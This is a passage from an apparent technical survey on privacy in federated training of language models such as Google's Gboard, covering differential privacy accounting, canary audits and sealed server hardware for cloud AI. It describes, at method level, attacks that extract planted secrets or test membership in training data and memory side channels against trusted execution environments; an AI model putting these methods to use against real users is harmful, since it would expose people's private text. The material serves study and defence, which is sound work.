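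Organisations can check more of this than phone owners can. Five hospitals, for example, know one another and can compare fingerprints of the model before each round, but a phone owner has no practical way to find out whether the other phones exist.

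## Limiting what the learned model reveals about one person

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server, but the finished model still contains what it learned from the phones, and everyone who installs the keyboard gets a copy. If only one person types a particular clinic's name after "taxi to", a model that suggests the name reveals what she typed. An attacker may also try to find out only whether someone's data was used in training, which is called membership inference. If a clinic trains a model on its dialysis patients, knowing that someone's data was used reveals their illness.

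### What trained models give away

How much training text a model repeats depends on what the attacker knows and sees. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can query the finished model and knows how a training text begins. Three clients with different datasets trained a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Udsa and colleagues then gave the model the first 30 tokens of training texts and used plagiarism-detection software to compare its continuations with the real endings. The table shows how many openings produced a match.

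| Task | Ending from the same client | Ending from another client | Any ending, federated | Any ending, pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.34% | 0.05% | 0.43% | 0.56% |
| Dialogue | 1.53% | 1.45% | 3.99% | 3.42% |
| Question answering | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.92% | 2.15% |

Federated training did not clearly reduce memorisation compared with pooled training. The matching software counts paraphrases and similar ideas, so some matches may be harmless. In dialogue, the model matched other clients' texts almost as often as the same client's, which suggests the matches were stock phrases. Adding the proximal term, which penalises moving away from the server's weights, raised the rate of same-client matches in question answering from 1.45% to 3.68%.

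Planted secrets are a clearer test, because a model is unlikely to guess an invented card number. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, published in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, assumed that the attacker is another client. It knows the template around a secret, such as "Your verification code is", but not the secret. Their simulation had 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each of 700 rounds. The attack works as follows:

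1. The attacker saves the shared model from the rounds it joins.
2. It trains one reference model on ordinary sentences and another on ordinary sentences plus invented secrets. By comparing weight changes, it picks out the rounds in which a client with secrets took part. With one victim, it found 86% of those rounds, and 82% of its picks were right.
3. It exaggerates the weight changes in the layers that respond most to unusual text.
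4. It prompts the altered model with the template and keeps the three likeliest completions.

With Google's Gemma 2B model, the attack recovered 125 of 200 planted secrets. It recovered 137 when the attacker also sent tampered updates during training, and 142 when an honest-but-curious server gave the attacker the victims' own updates. The best membership test, on an older model, identified 61% of the texts that had been in the training data. In a test on real emails, encrypting the individual updates reduced the number of sensitive passages that a client working alone recovered from 67 to 64 of 125. The attacker doesn't need the updates, because every client receives the shared model.

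A server that receives each client's update separately can check whether a client trained on a specific text more easily than it can reconstruct an unknown one. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server. The server runs the suspected text through the model and measures how far the resulting vector lies from the subspace of the client's gradient, the same subspace that DAGER searches for tokens. If the client trained on the text, the distance is close to zero.

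The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a text from the training batch above one that was not in it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With 16 texts per client, AUC ranged from 0.73 to 1.0 across four language models and four datasets.

Secure aggregation might not stop this test, because the sum of 64 such clients' gradients is the gradient of a batch of 1,024 texts. With 1,024 short sentences in one batch, AUC on a 14-billion-parameter model was still between 0.64 and 0.96, depending on which part of the model the client trained. However, those parts were at least 2,560 numbers wide, and adapters of rank 4 to 64 would give the test far less information.

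### A limit on any attack

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what training releases. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε. Suppose that training without the owner's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that suggests the clinic's name. With ε = 1, including her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 10, the definition allows the chance to be multiplied by about 22,000, so it no longer limits the chance in this case. δ is a small amount added to this limit, and Google uses 10⁻¹⁰ for Gboard.

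Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that the limit applies to whatever anyone later does with the model, so a better attack cannot weaken it. The limit does not prevent the model from learning what many people type. If ten members of a family all type the same address, the guarantee for each person does not hide that address.

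Differential privacy should protect everything one person contributes. Many systems protect only single training examples, but a person may type their clinic's name in forty messages. A guarantee of ε per example weakens to kε for a secret that appears in k examples, and δ also grows. Apart from δ, the factor e^(kε) limits how much the secret can change the probability of any training result. With ε = 2, this factor is 7.4 for one example and about 3,000 for four.

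This may explain why differential privacy helped only partly in Rashid and colleagues' test. They added noise during each client's training on the emails. The attacker recovered 67 of 125 sensitive passages without the noise, 46 with ε = 8 and 29 with ε = 2. About 54% of the passages appeared more than once. Recovering 29 would be practically impossible if every passage were a random number that appeared once and ε = 2 covered everything the attacker saw. The emails are also public, so the model may have been trained on some of them before the experiment.

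Google protects the whole user in Gboard, or strictly the whole device, so someone with two phones counts as two people.

### Clip, add up, add noise

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google modifies federated averaging. A simplified round looks like this:

1. Each phone trains on its owner's data and calculates its update Δ.
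2. It clips the update to a maximum length C, by sending Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖). With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds random noise to every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.
4. The server divides the result by the number of phones and applies it to the model.

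Clipping each phone's whole update, rather than the gradient of each message, makes the protection apply to all of a user's data together. The server also stops giving more weight to phones with more data, because that would let some owners influence the model more than the clip allows.

Suppose 5,000 phones take part, with C = 1 and z = 5. The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 5 per weight, so the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 5/5,000 = 0.001. One phone can move the average by at most 1/5,000 = 0.0002. In the direction of that phone's update, the standard deviation of the noise is therefore five times the phone's greatest possible effect.

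The noise is also larger than the phones' average update. In a model with 10 million weights, noise of 0.001 per weight has a total length of 0.001 × √10,000,000, or about 3.2, while the average update has a length of at most 1 because each update is clipped to that limit. Learning still works because the noise points in a new random direction each round, while useful changes tend to repeat. If the average update had length 0.1 and always pointed the same way, the updates would add up to a length of 0.1T after T rounds, and the noise to about 3.2√T. The two would be equal after about 1,000 rounds.

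Training with more phones per round allows more noise without reducing accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones per round at z = 0.54 with 6,500 phones at z = 7. The noise on the average is about 0.0011 in both setups, and the models trained with 6,500 phones were as accurate or slightly more accurate. But the noise on the sum is 13 times larger with 6,500 phones, relative to one person's influence.

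### Who adds the noise

The server can add the noise, or the phones can. The figures in the table use the same example.

| Arrangement | Each phone adds, per weight | Noise on the average, per weight | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | nothing | 0.001 | the server, to add the noise and protect the updates |
| Distributed | 0.071 | 0.001 | secure aggregation, and enough other phones to add their share |
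| Local | 5 | 0.071 | only her own phone |

Local noise gives the strongest protection against the server, but it makes the average about 71 times noisier than central noise does. The factor is √5,000, because independent noise from 5,000 phones only partly cancels.

With distributed noise, each of 5,000 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of 5/√5,000, or 0.071, which gives the sum a standard deviation of 5. If a third of the phones drop out or omit their noise, that total falls to 4.1. One phone's noise is far too small to protect an update that the server can see separately. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered typed words from such updates to a Gboard model despite small local noise.

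*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* presents distributed noise, where each phone adds a share of the noise, as an extra layer of protection "even against a malicious server". That claim is too strong if the server can fill the rest of the cohort with fake phones, because only the real phone's own share of the noise would then hide its update.

Central noise protects against people who see the model but not the updates. At Google, some engineers can access the model after every round, and phones download these intermediate versions, so the guarantee has to cover every round.

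### Adding up the rounds

Each round in which the owner takes part reveals a little more about her. A convenient measure of the total is ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. With independent noise, one participation costs ρ = 1/(2z²), and the costs add up. The conversion to a privacy budget is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With z = 5, one participation gives ρ = 0.02, and so ε = 1.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Four participations give ρ = 0.08 and ε = 2.8, and 100 give ρ = 2 and ε = 15.6. While ρ is small, the square-root term dominates, so quadrupling the participations about doubles ε. *CANIFE* (2022) gives the same rule of thumb, that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

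Ordinary accounting can lower these figures if the server picks participants uniformly at random, because an attacker then doesn't know which rounds to examine. Phones don't meet this condition, because the server has little control over when they are available. Google therefore needed a method whose guarantee does not depend on random selection.

### Noise that cancels in later rounds

When the noise added in each round is independent, it accumulates in the model's weights. Google's method, DP-FTRL (differentially private "follow the regularised leader"), correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

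Pillutla and colleagues explain the idea with a simple version. Let z_t be fresh random noise in round t. The server adds z_t − λz_{t−1}, which removes a fraction λ of the previous round's noise. After n rounds, the total noise in the model is

z_n + (1 − λ)(z_1 + … + z_{n−1})

Over 100 rounds with λ = 0.9, the variance of the total noise is about twice that of one round's fresh noise, compared with 100 times for independent noise.

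The saving is smaller than this suggests, because later models reveal something about the earlier noise. To give the same guarantee to a person who takes part once, the server has to use fresh noise with 1/(1 − λ²) = 5.3 times the variance. The total noise variance in the final model is then about 10.5 instead of 100, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about three.

The privacy guarantee weakens each time a phone takes part, and it weakens more when the rounds are close together. In this example, ρ is 3.8 times as large for a phone that takes part in two consecutive rounds as for one that takes part once, if both updates push in the same direction. It is 2.0 times as large if the two rounds are 50 apart. Google's phones use a timer that keeps them from joining again for a set number of days.

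DP-FTRL, as Google first used it, arranges the rounds in a binary tree and adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. With 128 rounds, each update is included in eight blocks. Any running total combines only a few blocks, so it contains only a few noise terms.

Matrix factorisation searches for a better pattern than the tree. Let G be the list of updates and A the table of ones and zeros that turns it into running totals. The method splits A into a product BC and releases

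B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent noise. The entries of C determine how much noise privacy requires, and those of B determine how much of it reaches the model, so software can search for the pair with the smallest error. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), factorisation needed 1.75 times less noise than the tree over 128 rounds for the same guarantee.

Pillutla and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a toy model that has two weights and trains for 40 steps. Correlated noise raised the average error in the estimates of single updates from 1.10 to 1.70, but cut the average error in the running totals, which determine the model, from 6.02 to 2.34.

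### Gboard's guarantees

In 2022, Google's Spanish next-word model for Spain became the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee, at ρ = 0.81. Xu and colleagues then trained more than twenty Gboard models in this way, using at least 6,500 phones per round and z = 7. The table shows four of their next-word models. The values in the last column come from the conversion formula with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

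| Language and country | Estimated phones | Participations per phone, at most | Smallest gap | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 8 | 54 rounds | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| French, France | 2.79 million | 5 | 180 rounds | 0.89 | 9.9 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 3 | 526 rounds | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3 | 909 rounds | 0.45 | 6.9 |

Google's tighter conversion gives 9.01 for ρ = 0.89, instead of the formula's 9.9. Small populations make strong guarantees difficult because the same phones have to take part again sooner. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 per round, every phone has taken part after about 128 rounds.

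*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Changing only the noise, from the tree method to matrix factorisation, lowered ε for the Spain model from 5.37 to 3.42. The Brazil model reached 0.994 with more than 12,000 phones per round and each phone taking part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. These figures predate Google's move to sealed server hardware.

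Xu and Zhang call ε = 10 "reasonable" and ε = 1 "strong". Bell-curve noise gives more protection than ε alone conveys, so the first label is less generous than the factor e¹⁰ suggests. Pillutla and colleagues describe the best attacker's task as telling apart two bell curves of width 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ, which here equals √(2ρ). An attacker who starts with even odds that the owner took part can be right at most 66% of the time for the Spanish model in the table and 83% for the Portuguese one. An attacker who wrongly accuses one non-participant in 1,000 can identify at most 1.2% and 12% of participants respectively. For the Brazilian model, with ε = 0.994, the best guess from even odds is right about 53% of the time.

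These limits are calculated for an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees every round's model. They also depend on the software being correct, and Xu and colleagues do not count the small privacy loss from choosing the training settings.

### What audits can measure

Auditors estimate the real leakage by planting artificial participants, called canaries, and trying to detect them. If a test catches a share TPR of the canaries that took part and wrongly flags a share FPR of those that did not, the definition implies

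ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

A test that catches 30% and wrongly flags 1% shows that ε is at least 3.4. If the developers had promised ε = 1, the audit would have exposed a mistake in their software or mathematics.

The number of canaries limits what such an audit can show. Suppose a perfect test classifies 1,000 participating canaries and 1,000 absent ones without error. With 95% confidence for each rate, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% and the true detection rate as low as 99.7%, so the audit could only show that ε is at least 5.8 and could not distinguish a budget of 8.9 from one of 50. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of protection for whole users, applies such confidence limits. It also chooses the test's threshold on one set of results and measures the error rates on another, so that tuning does not inflate the estimate.

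Auditing privacy in a single training run takes less computation. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) uses canary clients that send random updates at the maximum length whenever they take part. After training, the auditor measures how closely the final model's changes align with each canary's update, compared with what chance would produce, and fits a bell curve to the results. With 10 million weights and a single release of noisy data, the method estimated ε at 1.00 and 10.0, matching the theoretical values of 1.0 and 10.0. *Let's Ask Gauss* also audits in one run. It uses 5,000 canaries and reverses the correlation between rounds before looking for them.

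Xu and Zhang write that audits suggest models may be more private than their formal guarantees imply. That is plausible for an outsider who can only query the finished model. The one-shot method measures leakage from the final weights, but Rashid and colleagues' attack worked better on models saved during training than on the final one. A low audit result shows only that a particular attack found little, so it cannot replace the formal limit for clients who see every version of the model.

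### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues compared Gboard models trained with differential privacy to earlier neural models trained without it, for users in the United States, Brazil and India. The rate at which people chose a suggested word changed little, by between −0.39% and +0.19%, and prediction accuracy rose slightly. This was partly because Google first trained the new models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

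Gboard's conditions are also unusually good, with models of 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and millions of phones available. At 0.001 per weight, the total noise in a 3-billion-weight model would have a length of about 55, which is another reason to train only an adapter.

With five hospitals and z = 5, protecting each hospital as a single client would add noise of 1 to every weight of the average, while a hospital could move the average by at most 0.2. The hospitals would have to protect each patient instead, by clipping each patient's contribution separately. With 1,000 patients each, they could then use the same noise as 5,000 phones, as long as no patient has records in more than one hospital.

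Accuracy falls much more when each client's own update has to carry enough noise. Deng and colleagues clipped gradients to length 1 and tested several noise levels. The attack worked in most tests with noise of 0.01, but noise that small gives no meaningful guarantee, although their abstract describes the attack as effective under strong differential privacy. With noise of 0.1 or more, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing. The model's accuracy also fell, from 91% to between 51 and 56%, which made it nearly useless on a task with two possible answers.

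Removing recognisable personal details before training can help where the noise would degrade the model too much. In Rashid and colleagues' email test, this reduced the number of passages an attacker recovered from 67 to 41 without making the model worse. Noise with ε = 8 reduced the number to 46 but raised the model's perplexity from 62 to 75. However, the filter caught the details in only 47% of the passages, and a filter gives no guarantee for the ones it misses.

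Clipping puts people who write differently from everyone else at a greater disadvantage. It shrinks long updates most, and a phone is likely to produce a long update when its owner's language differs from the shared model's. When Google sets the clipping length automatically, it aims for the median update length, so clipping shortens about half of the updates in a round.

The noise then hides patterns that only a few people share. In the example with 5,000 phones, five people who push the model in the same direction can move the average by at most 0.001, which equals the noise in that direction. Fifty people can move it ten times as far. A regional expression with few users in each cohort therefore takes many more rounds to learn than a common one. When a language has few users, they also get a weaker privacy guarantee for the same accuracy, as in Portugal.

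Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that learned the owner's private vocabulary from her alone would break the guarantee. An adapter that stays on her phone can still learn those words.

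## Sealed server hardware for cloud inference and training

With central noise, the phone owner has to trust the company to add the noise. Offloading requires similar trust, because a cloud model has to read her request to answer it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can reduce how much she has to trust the company. The company still owns and runs the server, but the processor hides the program's memory from the company's staff and gives phones evidence of which program is running.

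Cryptography alone cannot yet keep data private while large models process it in the cloud. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the security firm NCC Group's review of a Google service, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) considered two alternatives to sealed hardware, computing on encrypted data and splitting the work between independent companies. They concluded that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

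### How a TEE proves which program it runs

Most of the systems in this section use confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run many of them. The hypervisor, the software that manages them, can normally read everything in their memory. Two features of server processors, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, encrypt a confidential virtual machine's data whenever it leaves the processor and stop the hypervisor from altering it.

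The phone also needs to know which program is behind the encryption. It finds out through remote attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the process on AMD processors, which in simplified form works like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the software.
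2. The software creates a public key and a matching private key. The private key never leaves the virtual machine.
3. The processor signs a report. It contains the fingerprints of the software and the public key, the version of the chip's own firmware, and a random number that the phone has just sent. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.
4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key, a copy of which comes with the app.
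5. The phone looks for the software's fingerprint in a public log. If it is there, the phone sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can read.

If an engineer adds a line of code that copies every request to a file, the software's fingerprint changes and phones refuse to connect. The company could publish the new fingerprint in the log, but then outsiders could find it. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove or change old entries.

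Data may sit in storage before the program that will process it is running, so a key management service, which also runs inside TEEs, holds the decryption keys. It releases them only to programs on the list that the phone approved when it uploaded the data.

### Private cloud assistants

Apple, Google and Meta all use TEEs or similar hardware to answer requests that are too heavy for a phone. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for the more demanding features of its Apple Intelligence assistant. Willison (2024) quoted Apple's central promise that devices would send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple released source code for key components and a tool for running the server software on a Mac that October, according to Apple Security Research.

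Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, it announced an extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics processors and Intel's TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public ledger of every Google machine in the system. If a compromised component could leak user data, proof of which software it runs must rely on hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple still approves all the software, and planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

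Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD processors for most steps and Google's own AI chips, TPUs, to run its Gemini models. Google treats the TPUs as equivalent to a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The three companies let outsiders check different things. The table shows Apple's service as of June 2026, Google's as of November 2025 and Meta's as of October 2026.

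| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server programs | published for anyone to inspect | only the fingerprints published | available to researchers Meta considers eligible |
| Who checks the attestation | the user's device | Google's internal systems | the user's device |
| Log of approved programs | public, append-only | ledger published by Google | kept by Cloudflare, another company |
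| Outside testing | research tools, and access to live servers in research mode | review by NCC Group | reviews by NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

Google's arrangement requires the most trust. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone encrypts its request with a public key that comes with its software. An internal Google service keeps the matching private key and uses it for a server only after another internal system, Borg Prime, has checked that server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator should not be able to read anyone's data, but that Google as an organisation could if it chose to. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) includes a plan to let outside experts inspect the attestation in later releases.

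Meta's system lets users check more, but researchers cannot inspect the models or the system prompts, the standing instructions the models receive. Meta also acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is a simple list and does not use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked fingerprints that lets anyone detect a changed or missing entry. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to alter the log.

Google and Meta also try to prevent an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular user's requests to it. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the company Fastly relays requests to Meta so that Meta does not see where they come from. The phone proves that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose copy it is. Google uses outside relays too. Anderson and colleagues found that someone who measured the timing of traffic through these relays might be able to identify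 users under particular conditions, but rated this as hard to exploit.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) does not protect against mistakes in the software it runs. CyberInsider reported that Trail of Bits, a security firm, found 28 problems in Meta's system, including eight of high severity. Some of the 28 affected confidentiality and resistance to insiders, which the system is supposed to guarantee. Meta fixed most of the problems before launch.

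Assistants that act for their users also have to send some information out of the TEE. Meta's service can now search the web, so its model's queries have to reach a search engine. An assistant that books a table has to send the user's booking to the restaurant, even if the hardware protects the reasoning behind it.

### Servers that remember and a vault on the phone

These services limit the damage from a breach by not storing user data long-term. Google's 2025 design discards a user's data at the end of each session. With Meta's service, the phone resends the conversation history with every request, so the server does not have to store it.

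Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer in September 2026, and Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) described it as a plan. An assistant could then learn a user's seating preference on her phone and use it on her laptop. The memory would also make a breach more serious. An intruder who defeated the protection of a server without memory could read only the requests passing through it, but a stored memory could hold years of preferences and appointments.

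Google is also adding isolated areas to the phone itself. On 7 October 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced AISeal, which keeps an encrypted database of personal context, such as emails and calendar entries, in a protected virtual machine on the phone. An agent inside the virtual machine could search the database and summarise the owner's day, and only the summary would leave. This should protect the data even if an attacker takes over Android. Google still has to connect AISeal to AICore, the service that runs Android's on-device models. AISeal defends against malicious software on the phone and doesn't protect data that the owner's assistant sends to the cloud.

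### Counting and classifying private data in a TEE

A cloud assistant returns its answer to the person who asked, but a company that learns from many users sees the results itself. The system therefore has to limit the queries the company can run as well as the data it can read.

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out Google's design and listed ways in which an operator could cheat without ever decrypting an upload:

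- It could run the same analysis repeatedly with fresh noise and average the results. After 100 runs, the noise would shrink to a tenth.
- It could compare results with and without the owner's data, or surround her upload with fake ones, as a malicious server can with secure aggregation.
- It could submit many copies of her upload, so that it dominates the total.
- It could restart the system from an old saved state, so that the system has no record of an analysis it has already run.

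The key management service blocks most of these attacks by recording what each program has already done. Differential privacy protects against the fake uploads. Because the program in the TEE adds all the noise, the owner's guarantee holds even if every other upload is fake. Distributed noise does not provide this protection.

Google first used the design in the Gboard keyboard, to find words missing from its dictionaries. Phones upload unfamiliar words, and a program in a TEE limits how many words each phone contributes, counts them, adds noise and releases only the words with high counts. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that it found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. The older method, in which each phone added its own noise, took weeks. It guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at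 individual uploads. The new one guarantees ε = ln 3 per phone per week, so one phone's data can make any result at most about three times as likely.

A later version uses a language model to read the data. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* describes its use with Google's Recorder app. A 4-billion-parameter model in a TEE sorts transcripts into categories such as reminders and business meetings, and Google's analysts see only noisy counts. In Tandon's example, the system withholds the category "alien encounter". Google's production runs handle up to about 100,000 inputs on ordinary processors, but speed and memory limits make it difficult to use models above 20 billion parameters.

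A similar program might help agents share written lessons. A model in a TEE could read the lessons privately and release only those that enough different people support. Releasing whole sentences with a formal privacy guarantee is harder than releasing counts, and neither Tandon nor Van Overveldt and Ramage report doing so.

### Training on encrypted uploads

In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced that Google was training Gboard models this way. The owner's phone takes part as follows:

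1. While charging and on Wi-Fi, the phone prepares the training data that the task needs.
2. It downloads a public key from the key management service. It checks that the log lists both the service's software and the access policy for this task. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it.
3. It encrypts the data, attaches the policy and uploads both. The phone then has nothing more to do.
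4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key management service checks the attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the program matches the policy.
5. The main TEE hands parts of the calculation to other TEEs after checking their attestation. In Google's experiments, 14 machines shared the work.
6. In each round, the program selects a cohort of uploads and trains on them with differential privacy. Google receives only the models that the program releases.

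The system also limits reruns after a crash. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a model every ten. If it crashes in round 206, it may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state. Repeating round 200 would produce a second model with different noise, and the two models together would reveal more than the privacy guarantee allows.

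The decryption keys expire, so if the limit is 30 days and uploads take six, training has to finish within 24 days. Daly and colleagues describe the expiry limit as "best-effort", so it is weaker than the other rules.

Google originally promised that messages never leave the phone, and now promises that only listed programs can read them. Most attacks on individual updates do not apply to the new system as long as its hardware stays secure, because Google no longer receives individual updates. Any information extracted by a tampered model like MineGrad's would still have to pass through clipping and noise.

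If the hardware fails, however, an intruder could read the messages themselves, a risk that Avent and colleagues warned of in 2019. Google's system for measuring its safety classifiers avoids this problem but does not train models.

### Results in Gboard

More phones can contribute when they only have to upload data. In the older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training for a Japanese model, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished, for example because their owners unplugged them. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Nearly all the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

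The new data is also less skewed. The older system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, a bias that McMahan and colleagues predicted in 2016. The new system uses every upload about equally, although phones that are rarely charged on Wi-Fi are still less likely to upload data.

Collecting the data first also strengthens the privacy guarantee. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could train for about 1,820 rounds before reusing any upload. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each upload at most three times. In the older system, phones could return after six days, and some could have taken part eight times. The table compares the two systems at 5,000 rounds.

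| | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Participations per phone, at most | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap between them | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system needs a little over half as much noise for the same guarantee. Its advantage shrinks suddenly if training runs long enough to use some uploads a fourth time, which happens here after about 5,470 rounds. Daly and colleagues therefore recommend stopping just before such a point.

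In a test on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model did not noticeably change typing speed or the share of words that people corrected. Its privacy budget was ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. Training took three weeks, compared with two months.

Daly and colleagues describe the new budget as three times smaller, which is true of ρ. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion formula from the previous section gives an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, a drop of a little under half. An attacker who starts with even odds that someone's data was in the training set could be right at most 71% of the time with the old model and 63% with the new one.

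The test shows that Google could strengthen the guarantee without making typing worse, but it isn't evidence that typing improved, despite the abstract's claim that the new system produces more accurate models. Google tried only one combination of training settings per model, so better results may be possible.

The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. That is at the lower end of what Daly and colleagues in 2024 called the practical limit for training across phones, so the new system has not yet removed that limit. Larger models will probably need graphics processors or TPUs inside the protected system. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had paired a new TPU with AMD processors to offer confidential AI computing.

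Google's operators cannot read the uploads, but they can still see which ones the program uses in each round, so the privacy guarantee must hold against an attacker who knows this. If the program hid its choices, for example by requesting more uploads than it uses, the same noise would give a smaller privacy budget.

### How the hardware can leak

The processor hides the contents of a program's memory, but the hypervisor can still observe which parts of it the program uses. Indirect leaks like this are called side channels. AMD, Intel and Arm do not promise to prevent the main ones, so that is left to the program's developers. On AMD processors, an attacker can track which 4-kilobyte blocks of memory a program uses, or which 64-byte blocks with more effort.

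Suppose a program counts words in a table that gives each word its own place in memory. The operator submits a fake upload containing "dialysis" and notes which block of memory the program touches. It then submits the owner's upload. If the program touches the same block, the owner probably typed the word. The noisy counts that the program later releases would reveal almost nothing about her, but the noise does not hide which blocks the program touched.

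Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SNPeek* that this type of attack is realistic. The paper, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, comes partly from Google and tests Google's own open-source code. The researchers attacked a TensorFlow Federated program that finds common entries across many phones, an application Google had deployed. The program was vulnerable on AMD hardware because its behaviour depended on the data it was processing. The developers acknowledged the problem and were working on protections.

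Training might leak in a similar way, although Zhang, Cheu and colleagues did not test it. A language model first looks up each token's vector in a table, at a location that depends on the token. A program can hide these lookups by accessing memory in a pattern that does not depend on the data. This slows the program down, and on AMD's hardware the program can still leak data. The hardware always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the hypervisor can tell when a value changes back to an earlier one. AMD plans to hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor on its newer Zen 5 processors.

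Leaks are much faster if an attacker can run their own code inside the TEE. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues sent data out of one this way at 497 kilobits per second, enough to send a 100-word message in about a hundredth of a second. Google's training system lets companies keep secret the code for a step that processes each user's data, and load it when the program starts. Daly and colleagues argue that this cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee, except through side channels. Because nobody outside the company can read that code, an auditor can't rule out that it leaks data deliberately.

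Other processors have similar weaknesses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) analysed side channels on Intel's TDX and noted that most deployments leave them out of the attacks they aim to protect against. Apple is an exception, and it also requires the hypervisor and other host software to be public and attested, which would make it harder for the operator to run a version that spies on memory use.

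*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could sign a false report that a phone couldn't tell from a real one. Ledgers of approved machines, such as Apple's, limit the use of keys stolen from processors outside the ledger, but not from those in it.

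Physical attacks have become more practical too. In 2025, several research teams defeated the protections of recent server processors by inserting inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. Eichner and colleagues had excluded physical attacks from their 2024 design on the grounds that such attacks required great sophistication and had no known remedy. Meta acknowledges that the memory of its Nvidia processors is unencrypted, as are the links between the processors in some uses. It relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections.

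### Whom the owner still has to trust

Eichner and colleagues argue that their design divides trust between the chip maker and the operator, so privacy fails only if the chip has a flaw and someone at the operator exploits it. This is better than trusting the operator alone, but the two risks are not independent, because the company that runs the data centre has the physical access that the strongest attacks need. The argument is more convincing for Apple's software in Google's data centres, where a physical attacker would have to get past two companies, than for Google's software on Google's own premises.

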